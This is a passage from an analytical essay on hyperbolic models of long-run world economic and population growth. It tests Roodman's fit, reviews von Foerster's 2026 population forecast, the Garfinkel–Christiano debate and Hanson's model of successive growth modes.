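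## Checking the fit and the record of earlier forecasts

A curve that starts at 6.5% growth, when the world economy has been growing at 3.7%, is already wrong. One way to see how wrong is to compare the model with the historical data it was fitted to. Another is to check how earlier forecasts of this kind turned out, the best known of which gave the date 13 November 2026.

### Where each figure falls in its predicted range

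Roodman's fitted model predicts a distribution for each GWP figure from the one before it. The recorded figure for 1820, for example, is $741 billion, which is at about the 65th percentile of the predicted distribution.

If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with about a tenth of them below 10 and half below 50. They should also be independent, so that knowing the percentile at one date doesn't help predict the next.

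Roodman checked evenness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual spread of the percentiles and a perfectly even one. The preferred fit passes with a p-value of 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 49% of the time if the model were right. This is weak evidence for the model, because with only 35 observations the gap has to reach about 22 percentage points before the test rejects the model at the usual 5% level. The version with annual figures after 1950 has 97 observations and fails, with a p-value of 0.005. Roodman suspects that the preferred version may pass only because its smaller sample makes the test less sensitive. The model's yearly shocks are also larger than those on record, which would make annual figures bunch in the middle of their predicted ranges.

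The preferred fit fails the independence test, with a p-value of 0.007. The fits to the other three versions of the GWP series and to world population fail too. Roodman's chart of the percentiles shows why, as they climb steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at each date after 1960. He does not print the values, so the table gives approximate ones recalculated from his coefficients. The table also uses his figures for a new comparison between the growth rate that the equation implies at the start of each period and the average growth recorded over that period.

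| Period | Implied growth per year | Recorded growth per year | Percentile of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 65 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99 |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 87 |
| 1940–1950 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 28 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 96 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 92 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 67 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 43 |
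| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 34 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.8% | 3.9% | 34 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 22 |

Growth was above the fitted curve in every period from 1700 to 1980 except the decade of the Second World War, and it has been below the curve in every period since. Independent shocks seldom produce runs like these, so the runs are evidence of long spells of fast or slow growth, which would widen the range of explosion dates.

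This test is partly circular, because the coefficients come from data that already include both the Industrial Revolution and the later slowdown. Roodman ran a second version in which he predicted each figure from a model fitted only to earlier ones, accounting for parameter uncertainty. The fitting often fails for the earliest dates because there is little data, and becomes stable around 1500. The pattern is stronger in this version. Figures from the first century or so of the Industrial Revolution (1820, 1870 and 1913) are surprisingly high, and those since 1960 are surprisingly low. Someone using this method in real time would have predicted too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades.

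Roodman also reports a result more favorable to the model: most of the record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulations that all start in 10,000 BCE. This is a weak test, since he chose the coefficients to fit this one history and the simulated paths vary widely, with explosion dates thousands of years apart. Even under a correct model, actual output would have only a one in five chance of falling in that band at any given date.

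### Growth on the curve and growth on record

The largest mismatch before industrialization is in the first millennium. At the GWP level of 1 CE, the fitted equation implies growth of 0.16% a year, but recorded growth averaged 0.04% over the next thousand years. Without shocks, the equation predicts output of about $1.3 trillion in the year 1000, eleven times the recorded $120 billion. With shocks included, it gives roughly a 1% chance of output that low.

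The evenness test barely detects this shortfall, because it spreads it across eight observations, each only moderately low. The 1% deserves some caution, because the worst stretch of any long series will look improbable and the population figures for these centuries are poor. Still, a thousand years is a long time for growth to run at a quarter of the rate the equation implies.

The match is much better after 1700, with implied growth of 0.4% against 0.5% recorded. The curve rises too slowly for most of the period from 1820 to 1980 and too fast afterwards, with implied growth of 7.1% in 2019 against 2.9% recorded. These errors cancel, so the curve still passes close to the actual level of output in 2019. An equation can therefore match the total rise in output over twelve thousand years and still be a poor guide to how fast output is rising at the end, which matters most for a forecast of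 the next few decades.

### Why the explosion date recedes

Roodman's series ends in 2019. If GWP in 2026 is 20% above its 2019 level, it has grown by an average of 2.6% a year through the pandemic and the recovery. With the preferred coefficients unchanged, the median wait from 2026 is then about 25 years, and the median explosion date moves from 2047 to 2051. Any increase between 15% and 25% gives a median date within a year of 2051.

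Starting from 2019, the model's median forecast for 2026 is about $124 trillion, nearly 70% above the 2019 level. A 20% rise would give $88 trillion, which is at about the 14th percentile and would continue the downward trend in the table.

The date moves because the wait depends only on the level of output. A year of growth at rate g shortens the wait by

B × g × wait

years, where B is the scale effect. For the explosion date to stay where it is, the wait has to shrink by a full year every year. In 2019, that required growth of about 6.5%. Growth of 2.6% shortens the wait by only about 0.4 years, so the date recedes by 0.6 years for every year that passes.

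The same calculation can start from any earlier level of GWP:

| Starting from GWP in | Median wait (years) | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 118 | 2068 |
| 1960 | 92 | 2052 |
| 1970 | 70 | 2040 |
| 1980 | 57 | 2037 |
| 1990 | 48 | 2038 |
| 2000 | 41 | 2041 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2043 |
| 2019 | 28 | 2047 |
| 2026 (if 20% above 2019) | 25 | 2051 |

All these dates use coefficients estimated from data up to 2019, so nobody could have calculated them at the time. They show when growth was fast enough to keep up with the curve. The date came 31 years closer between 1950 and 1980 and has since moved 14 years further away.

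The forecast date recedes faster over time, because the shorter the wait, the faster growth must be to keep the date fixed. If growth holds at 3% a year, the wait halves about every 42 years. It would be 12.5 years in 2068, when the model would forecast an explosion in 2080, and a little over 6 years in 2110. The equation rules out steady growth, so if growth did stay steady, the model would keep forecasting an explosion that never happened.

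Re-estimating the coefficients moves the date further. With Roodman's series cut off in 2000, the median forecast was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 postponed it by sixteen years, to 2047.

A receding date does not by itself refute the model, which allows for periods of slow growth. Fast enough growth would make the predicted date earlier again, by about five months each year if growth were 10%. But a forecaster told that the explosion is 25 years away should also know that the same model put it 28 years away seven years earlier.

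### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The oldest forecast of this type, by von Foerster and colleagues, has now reached its date. They fitted world population up to 1958 with a curve that becomes infinite late in 2026. *Science* published hostile letters about the forecast in 1961. The historian Alan MacEachern discovered from von Foerster's papers that at least one was a joke (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*). Von Foerster took that letter for criticism, wrote a withering rebuttal and had to revise it just before publication.

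Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists later discussions and checks of the 1960 forecast: a 1962 reply by the original authors on the difference between projections and forecasts, James Serrin's 1975 note *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and Umpleby's own 1987 note, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population was still ahead of the 1960 formula in 1987, as that title says. The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series and, for 2026, with about 8.3 billion, the figure in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

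| Start of year | 1960 formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Recorded relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +9% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +13% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | +7% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | −1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | −12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | −37% |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 | −67% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | −96% |

This forecast was very good for three decades. *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (Último Segundo, 2026) cites MacEachern as saying that it did better in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. Textbooks repeated it, and it was mentioned in a Canadian parliamentary committee and in a US Supreme Court case on abortion.

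Writers disagree about when the model failed. SciTechDaily dates the failure to about 1993. According to an abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010), population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, the halfway point, but data up to 2010 no longer support the model. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, say the divergence had been evident since the late 1970s.

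Comparing growth rates separately from levels resolves most of this disagreement. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so it rises every year. Actual population growth peaked at a little over 2% in the early 1960s and later declined, falling below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. By then population was 13% above the forecast, and it took until 1993 for that lead to disappear. Serrin's check came when the lead was near its largest, and Umpleby's came more than a decade after the growth rate had fallen below the formula's. In both cases, comparing only the population level with the forecast would have shown nothing wrong.

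Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues use a more sensitive check. On a hyperbolic curve, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the explosion date. They applied this check to a series of 206 population figures and found that the 1960 equation describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that a different pattern has held for the last six decades. They smoothed the historical estimates before calculating growth rates, which makes the early part of the fit look cleaner than the evidence is. The recent break does not depend on the smoothing, because population counts since 1950 are good. The earlier pattern was therefore ending within a few years of the 1960 paper's publication. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding.

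About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted day in November 2026. The paper's margin of error of five and a half years extends to 2032, but moving the explosion date to the end of that margin, with the other constants unchanged, would still put the population at 33 billion in November 2026.

A hyperbolic curve's match to the level of GWP is weak evidence that the trend is continuing, because a break shows up much sooner in the growth rate. Recorded GWP growth has been below the rate implied by Roodman's curve since the 1980s.

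### Refitting the population curve

Someone who wants to save the equation can refit it with a later date. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* points out that an explosion around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is raised from 0.99 to 1.17. A later date makes the curve rise more gently and a larger exponent offsets this, so the two curves are hard to tell apart far from the explosion.

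In 2001, forty years after the original paper, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette also could not determine the explosion date to within two decades, using population data up to 2000. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that they tried three dates and found the best exponent for each: 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050.

All three curves fit later data less well. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate equals the exponent divided by the years left until the predicted date, so for 2026 these fits imply population growth of 22%, 7% and nearly 5% a year. Actual growth is about 1%, and even the lowest of the three implied rates is higher than any in the past.

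Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the whole record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that no single hyperbola covers it. His basic equation is

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. This is the growth equation with a scale effect of 1, plus a constant rate of growth. When population is small, the constant dominates and growth is nearly exponential. When it is large, the second term takes over and the curve becomes hyperbolic. He needs two sets of constants, and a correction for recent decades:

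| Period | Behaviour of population | Explosion date of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Nearly exponential, at about 0.04% a year | 3130, from the same curve as the next row |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Gradually accelerating | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Much faster, soon close to hyperbolic | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Falling below the hyperbolic curve | None; a peak in 2030 |

The two main curves cross in 1693, when the growth rate jumps about fourfold, to roughly 0.4% a year. Yakovenko attributes the jump to industry and fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

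This result undermines long-range extrapolation more than it supports it. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect data and the right equation would have put the explosion date in 3130. Within a few generations, population was on a curve that pointed to 2030, eleven centuries sooner, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that the change was coming. The details for the early millennia are less certain. Yakovenko takes his figures before 1800 from HYDE, a land-use database whose regular series includes many interpolated values, so the early curve may be smooth partly because of the compilers' interpolation.

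The 2030 explosion date is close to the one from 1960, but Yakovenko does not expect population to become infinite. He plots 1/N against time, which on a hyperbolic curve gives a straight line falling to zero. The data follow the line closely until about 2000 and then bend away above it. To describe the bend, he borrows a formula from physics for curves that approach zero and turn back:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

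The 32 in the formula keeps the denominator from reaching zero near 2030, so population peaks and then declines. In years far from 2030 it makes little difference, and the formula is nearly the ordinary hyperbola. With a small adjustment for the earlier years, the fitted peak is 8.23 billion.

The formula fits three centuries of data well, but its forecast comes mostly from its assumed shape. By construction, the population peaks at the old explosion date, 2030, and its fall afterward exactly mirrors its earlier rise. Population would drop by 2.4 billion in 32 years, to 5.8 billion in 2062. Yakovenko notes that the United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, and acknowledges that his own date could be a decade or two early.

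The forecast already seems somewhat low. The fitted curve gives about 8.17 billion people for 2026, but Popular Science gives a figure of 8.3 billion, which is higher even than the peak predicted for 2030. Part of the gap may come from the choice of data, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' for recent years.

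## Testing whether growth accelerated before the industrial era

Yakovenko needed two curves to describe world population before 2000, with growth jumping about fourfold where they cross in 1693. A single hyperbola fitted to the same record would not show that jump. If growth had been accelerating for millennia, the Industrial Revolution continued an old trend, and another acceleration would continue it again. But if growth stayed slow and roughly level until something changed between about 1500 and 1850, a scale effect (B) estimated from the whole record would mostly measure that one change, and forecasters would have far less history to extrapolate from.

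Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that growth changed only once. He found very little evidence that it followed a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution, and thought people know almost nothing about growth rates that far back. Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with parts of his argument in a long exchange of comments.

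### Growth rates before 1700

Grouping Kremer's population figures into longer periods gives these averages:

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 | 0.39% |
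| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |

Growth rose until 1 CE, dropped by about two thirds over the next thousand years, and did not pass its earlier peak until after 1500. The period from 1000 to 1500 began with five times as many people as the one from 1000 BCE to 1 CE. With a B of 0.55, growth should have been about 2.5 times as fast in the later period, but it was slower.

Garfinkel tested for acceleration by relating the growth rate of population to population raised to a power, B, as Kremer had. He started with data from 10,000 BCE and re-estimated B each time he added a later date. B did not become significantly greater than zero until roughly 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (a B of 0) and excludes Kremer's estimate of about 1.

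When long intervals get more weight, B is significantly above zero for most of the period, though still below 1. This result depends mainly on one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. When Garfinkel dropped it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until around the Industrial Revolution. That observation is also among the least certain, since HYDE's population for 5000 BCE is nearly four times the figure Kremer used.

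Kremer had run similar tests and drawn the opposite conclusion. In his weighted straight-line regressions, population had a significant effect on growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. Without the weights, the effect lost significance in samples ending during the decline of Rome, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and in the early seventeenth century. He also tested whether the relationship changed in 1800, and found a break only when he left out the data after 1960. The recent slowdown may therefore hide a break at the Industrial Revolution by pulling down the later part of the fitted line.

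Growth averaged 0.071% a year from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073% from then to 1600, so it barely accelerated after 1 CE. One argument for acceleration compares the 0.073% with an earlier average of 0.037%, but that average starts in 10,000 BCE and includes five nearly static millennia.

The comparison also depends on the population in 1 CE. Kremer's figure of 170 million is the lowest published estimate; the highest is 330 million. If the true figure was 231 million, growth averaged 0.041% a year both in the ten thousand years before 1 CE and in the fifteen hundred years after it. Christiano, who otherwise favours continuous acceleration, agreed that errors of this size are plausible and make it impossible to infer anything about growth from this comparison.

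### Why the full record does not settle the question

A regression on the whole record will give a B above zero even if the growth rate rose only once. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. For a more realistic case, suppose population grows by 0.05% a year as it rises from 4 million to 600 million, then by 1% a year until it reaches 7.6 billion. A power law drawn through the midpoints of these two eras (on a logarithmic scale) has a B of about 0.8, even though the growth rate was constant within each.

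AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the doubling time of GWP against its level and finds that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. AI Impacts describes this analysis as very crude and does not take a considered view. The plot has the same weakness as the regression, because a slow era followed by a fast one can also produce a sloping trend.

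Roodman objected that Garfinkel's example leaves out the statistical errors. If a smooth curve is the wrong model, neighbouring errors should be alike, and Kremer had checked for this. Testing the errors is reasonable, but the results do not favour the smooth curve. Neighbouring errors were alike in Kremer's main weighted regression, and Roodman's own model failed a test of whether its errors were independent. Roodman also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

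### Doubts about the ancient figures

Garfinkel gives his own regressions little weight because he considers most of the data unreliable. He traced Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had considered the danger that the data's compilers, McEvedy and Jones, had a growth model in mind. He thought they expected population to rise after major inventions and then level off, which would have worked against his result. But they defended their figure for 1 CE as fitting a rising curve, so they may also have smoothed the data.

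Archaeological remains provide a more direct record. Researchers use radiocarbon to date bones and charcoal from a region, count how many come from each period, and correct for the greater loss of older material. More remains suggest more people. Most of the graphs Garfinkel examined show a short burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, population then levels off or declines. Garfinkel did not analyze these data statistically, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that they are useless for this question. Christiano doubted that the data can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also pointed out that a randomly varying but continuous process would produce similar bursts.

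Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that prehistoric populations grew by about 0.04% a year over the long run, and that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foragers in North America at the same time. If this is right, it is evidence against both a steady rise in the growth rate and a lasting jump from farming.

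### Any scale effect above zero is enough

Roodman mainly criticized Garfinkel for testing the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. But output still reaches infinity at a finite date if B is any value above zero, such as 0.55. Rejecting a B of 1 shows that Kremer's estimate was too high, but it doesn't rule out accelerating growth.

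Garfinkel called this criticism completely valid. He had focused on the value 1 partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too rough to distinguish zero from values much smaller than 1. He then proposed a clearer test, under which the data from 5000 BCE to 1700 would be consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5.

His interval of −0.2 to 0.5 comes from data that start five thousand years earlier, but taken at face value, it is a borderline pass. For an economy growing at 3% a year, the explosion is 67 years away if B is 0.5, 167 years away if B is 0.2, and never comes if B is zero. The figures before 1700 cannot rule out any of these values, so they neither confirm nor refute Roodman's estimate.

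### The argument over separate transitions

Garfinkel thinks it more likely that something changed around the Industrial Revolution. A barrier to growth may have disappeared, or a new feedback may have begun. Most prominent economic historians he had read favour an account of this kind. He gives several reasons:

- Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. China was similarly advanced and had perhaps 30 times as many people, but made little technological progress in the same period.
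- Institutions can hold back growth whatever a country's size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history.
- Economies before industry depended on plants for nearly all their energy, as food, fodder or firewood. Fossil fuels removed that limit.

Christiano preferred a model of continuous acceleration with large random shocks. A model with three separate exponential eras needs more parameters, and it fits the period since 1500 badly because growth kept rising for centuries instead of jumping to a new constant rate. Garfinkel replied that a transition could itself take centuries. American crops such as maize and potatoes also raised Old World populations after 1500, which makes the underlying trend hard to see.

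Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how to count the evidence. Christiano expects growth to speed up after a certain number of doublings of output, rather than years. On that view, a thousand years in which output barely doubles is only one chance for growth to accelerate, so a long flat stretch in the ancient record is weak evidence against acceleration. Doublings have no special role in Garfinkel's unweighted regressions.

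Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about China, whose population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. Christiano thought China might have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel cited historians who attribute the population growth to new crops, newly cultivated land and wider markets. By one set of estimates, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Christiano accepted that the growth had probably been temporary, but regarded a delay of 500 years as normal in a model with such large shocks.

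The economic historian Anton Howes added that early progress may not show up in total output. When most of the economy was farming, even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing would barely have affected the total. Technological progress could therefore have sped up without raising measured growth much.

By the end of the exchange, the participants disagreed less about the future than about the past. Garfinkel judged the two accounts at least comparably plausible. Christiano said the new analysis did not change his conclusion, because history had only ever persuaded him that a takeoff might or might not come soon. Roodman thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes might all be over. Garfinkel added that even someone convinced of separate transitions should probably put the chance of at least one more above 50%, since growth had already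 jumped twice. That estimate has no date attached, so it is little help in judging whether a takeoff will come this century.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, gave his best guess that the data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, though he was far from confident. He thought better data might show a mixture of accelerating periods and distinct eras. Even if the data didn't fit accelerating growth, he would still expect a good chance of explosive growth this century, because Cold Takes would then rely on Hanson's model of successive growth eras. The fit does seem ambiguous for the world totals, but calling it reasonable is generous for the period between 5000 BCE and 1500.

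### Nielsen's claim that there was no break

In *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, Nielsen (2017) argues that the takeoff is an illusion. Like Yakovenko, Nielsen plots 1 divided by population. The result is a straight line, and Nielsen sees no reason to divide it into stagnation and takeoff. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, Nielsen (2015) had already concluded that world population never stagnated.

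With population in billions, the fitted line is 1/N = 8.724 − 0.004267t, where t is the calendar year. Comparing it with the figures used by Kremer and Roodman gives:

| Year | Nielsen's curve (millions) | Recorded (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 170 |
| 1000 | 224 | 265 |
| 1500 | 430 | 425 |
| 1700 | 680 | 610 |
| 1820 | 1,044 | 1,042 |
| 1950 | 2,479 | 2,516 |
| 2019 | 9,180 | 7,620 |

The fit between 1500 and 1950 is good for such a simple formula, which is evidence against a sudden jump in population growth around 1800. But population grew more slowly than the curve from 1000 to 1700 and faster afterward, rising by about 70% from 1700 to 1820 while the curve rose by 53%. This bend is hard to see in the plot because 86% of the line's fall between 1000 and 1950 comes before 1820, which leaves the industrial era in a narrow strip at the bottom.

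Nielsen's own results also contain breaks. The plot starts in 1000 CE because Nielsen found a massive transition from faster to slower hyperbolic growth between about 500 BCE and 500 CE. For Africa, Nielsen fits one line up to about 1870 and a much steeper one afterwards. A straight line for population also cannot rule out a takeoff in living standards. In Roodman's series, output per person grew by about 0.02% a year from 1 CE to 1820 and by 1.3% a year from 1820 to 2019.

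### Regions that developed separately

Kremer's comparison of regions separated by rising seas avoids some of the problems with world totals. By 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology, as his theory predicts. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, also fits the pattern. It covers only about 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Adding it lowers the probability of this ranking arising by chance from 1 in 24 to 1 in 120. Britain also fell behind after losing its land bridge to Europe in about 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming in about 4000 BCE and metalworking in about 2300 BCE.

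Tasmanians even lost skills that their ancestors had, such as making bone tools. Henrich (2004) explains this with a model of cultural evolution in which people copy the most skilled person they can but usually fall short. In a large group, someone occasionally matches or improves on the original, but in a small group this happens too rarely to keep complex skills from decaying. This supports the idea that population affects technology, but it suggests that progress requires a minimum population, which is different from growth that keeps rising with population.

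The comparison gives little support to Kremer's growth equation as a guide to timing. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, he needed each extra billion people to add 3.35 percentage points to annual population growth, more than six times the effect he estimated from world history. With 407 million people in the Old World, that implies growth of 1.4% a year in 1500, while the recorded world rate over the following century was about 0.25%. At the 3.35-point setting, the equation also implies that the Old World's population would have become infinite in about 1573.

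### When productivity growth began in England

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. Productivity here means how much the economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Their simplest model treats land as fixed, so wages fall as population rises:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

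They estimated α from the Black Death, which killed people for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s gives an α of 0.70. At that value, wages should rise by about 62% if half the population dies and productivity stays the same. Any larger rise would mean productivity had grown.

Population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, and then population recovered while wages fell. By 1630, both were almost the same as in 1300, which implies little productivity growth over those three centuries. After 1630, both rose together for long periods.

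The main version of the model adds capital and allows land to become less important after 1760. The table gives estimated productivity growth per decade, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Period | Simple version | Main version |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% (−1% to 2%) | 0% (−1% to 1%) |
| 1600 to about 1810 | 4% (2% to 10%) | 2% (1% to 4%) |
| After about 1810 | 19% (17% to 22%) | 5% (3% to 8%) |

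The most likely date for the first change is 1600, though the simple version gives only a 59% probability that it came before 1640. Other wage and population series give similar results. Productivity growth therefore seems to have started about two centuries before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution.

This does not prove that growth changed in sudden steps, because Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that it did. Their model has a constant average growth rate within each era, a break in 1810, and one earlier break between 1550 and 1800. Growth could also have accelerated very slowly before 1600. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, well within the estimated range.

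Roodman's curve fits less well. At the 1400 level of GWP, it implies growth of 0.26% a year, nearly all of it from population. In the main version of the English model, that growth would require productivity growth of about 1.4% per decade, slightly above the top of the range for the period before 1600. England was a small part of the world, so the mismatch is only mild evidence against the curve.

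The changing role of land is stronger evidence against fitting a single equation to all of history. In the main version of the English estimates, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860, as coal replaced plants as a source of energy. Kremer and Roodman both keep this kind of coefficient fixed. The estimates suggest that it changed substantially within a century, which supports Garfinkel's argument that industry altered how growth works.

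### Theories with one takeoff

Economists have also built models in which slow acceleration leads to a single rapid transition. Roodman calls the unified growth theory of Oded Galor and David Weil, published in 2000, perhaps the most comprehensive. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. While technology changes slowly, education brings little benefit, so parents use extra income to raise more children and living standards hardly improve. But the larger population gradually speeds up technological change.

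Eventually, technology changes fast enough to make education worthwhile. Educated people then improve technology faster, which makes education still more valuable. Population growth rises at first, because parents can afford more children, and later falls as they choose to have fewer and educate them more. If population levels off, education and the rate of technological progress settle at steady levels. The model therefore produces an Industrial Revolution but does not imply a second one.

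In Charles Jones's 2001 model, which he compared with population and income data from 25,000 BCE onwards, people and ideas also reinforce each other. He adds institutions that determine the share of society's output that goes to inventors. In his simulations, an increase in that share is the most important cause of the transition to modern growth. Garfinkel describes the model as combining parts of both accounts, because the feedback long predates the takeoff but a change in institutions affects its timing. Another improvement in institutions could raise growth again, but the model does not predict a date for one.

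Kremer used an earlier research equation by Jones to show how the same process can produce both accelerating and steady growth. In this equation, technology grows at the rate r·P^λ/A^θ, where P is population, A is technology and r is a constant. Kremer chose λ = 1.2 and θ = 0.6 to match two facts: population growth was roughly proportional to population for most of history, and modern technology improves by about 2% a year while population in the leading economies grows by 1%.

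As long as better technology leads to more people, these values give a B of 1 and explosive growth. Once births no longer rise with income, technology eventually grows λ/θ times as fast as population, which here means twice as fast. If population growth falls to 0.5% a year, technological progress slows to 1% a year, and if population stops growing, progress gradually slows towards zero. Steady acceleration before 1800 would therefore not be enough to predict another takeoff, because growth would accelerate again only if rising output once more increased the amount of research. Karnofsky expects AI to make this possible by automating research, and he uses the historical pattern only as supporting evidence.

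## Modelling history as a series of separate growth eras

If growth jumped from one steady rate to another instead of accelerating smoothly, a forecaster can still extrapolate from how far apart the jumps were and how much each one raised the growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson did this in a 2000 paper that Roodman describes as one of a kind.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BCE and 2000. Those from 10,000 BCE onwards are De Long's, including the extra fourfold growth he added for the period after 1800. For earlier dates, Hanson replaced Deevey's figures with two population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, based on genetic evidence, and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

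### Adding exponentials together

In Hanson's simplest version, world output is a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate forever. A fast-growing term can start out too small to notice and later overtake the rest. A new sector that grows 100 times as fast as the old one contributes about half of all growth once it makes up 1% of output.

This version uses four terms because three fit the data visibly worse. Three of the four correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other doubles every 58 years, and Hanson could not give it a natural interpretation. It seems to be needed because a plain sum switches from farming to industry more abruptly than the world economy did.

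Hanson therefore tried a second version with adjustable transitions. It combines an old term x and a new term y using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of output is then a weighted average of the two terms' growth rates, and the new term's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). When a is 1, output is the sum of the two terms. A higher a makes the transition sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual.

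For the change from hunting to farming, Hanson estimated a at 2.4. Once the farming term was twice as large as the hunting term, it had 84% of the weight. For the change from farming to industry, a is only 0.094, so even an industrial term 100 times as large as the farming term would have 61% of the weight. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers.

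| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of four exponentials** | | | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE (start of data) | 150-fold | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | 6.3 by 2000 |
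| **Adjustable transitions (CES)** | | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE (start of data) | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson measures the speed-up for hunting against the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier mode. Over the past 550 million years, the largest animal's mass doubled about every 70 million years and relative brain size about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all. This comparison is much looser than the others because brain size is not a measure of economic output.

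### How the fits compare

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four exponentials, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Each of Hanson's two versions has eight parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three. Hanson notes that the largest errors come from waves in output lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, so the 54 errors are not independent and provide much less evidence than 54 independent errors would. If they were independent, the better fit would easily justify the five extra parameters.

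Roodman objects that Hanson never specifies how random errors arise, which leaves no rigorous way to judge how good a fit is. This matters especially for the hyperbola, because a least-squares fit assumes that output stays near a single fixed path, whereas in Roodman's model each shock permanently changes the later path. The 10% error is therefore evidence against the fixed curve but not against hyperbolic growth with shocks.

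The evidence for choosing between Hanson's two versions is also weak. The CES version, which he prefers, has only 8.5% less total squared error than the other, but the two versions differ far more in their forecasts than in their fits.

### The speed and date of the next mode

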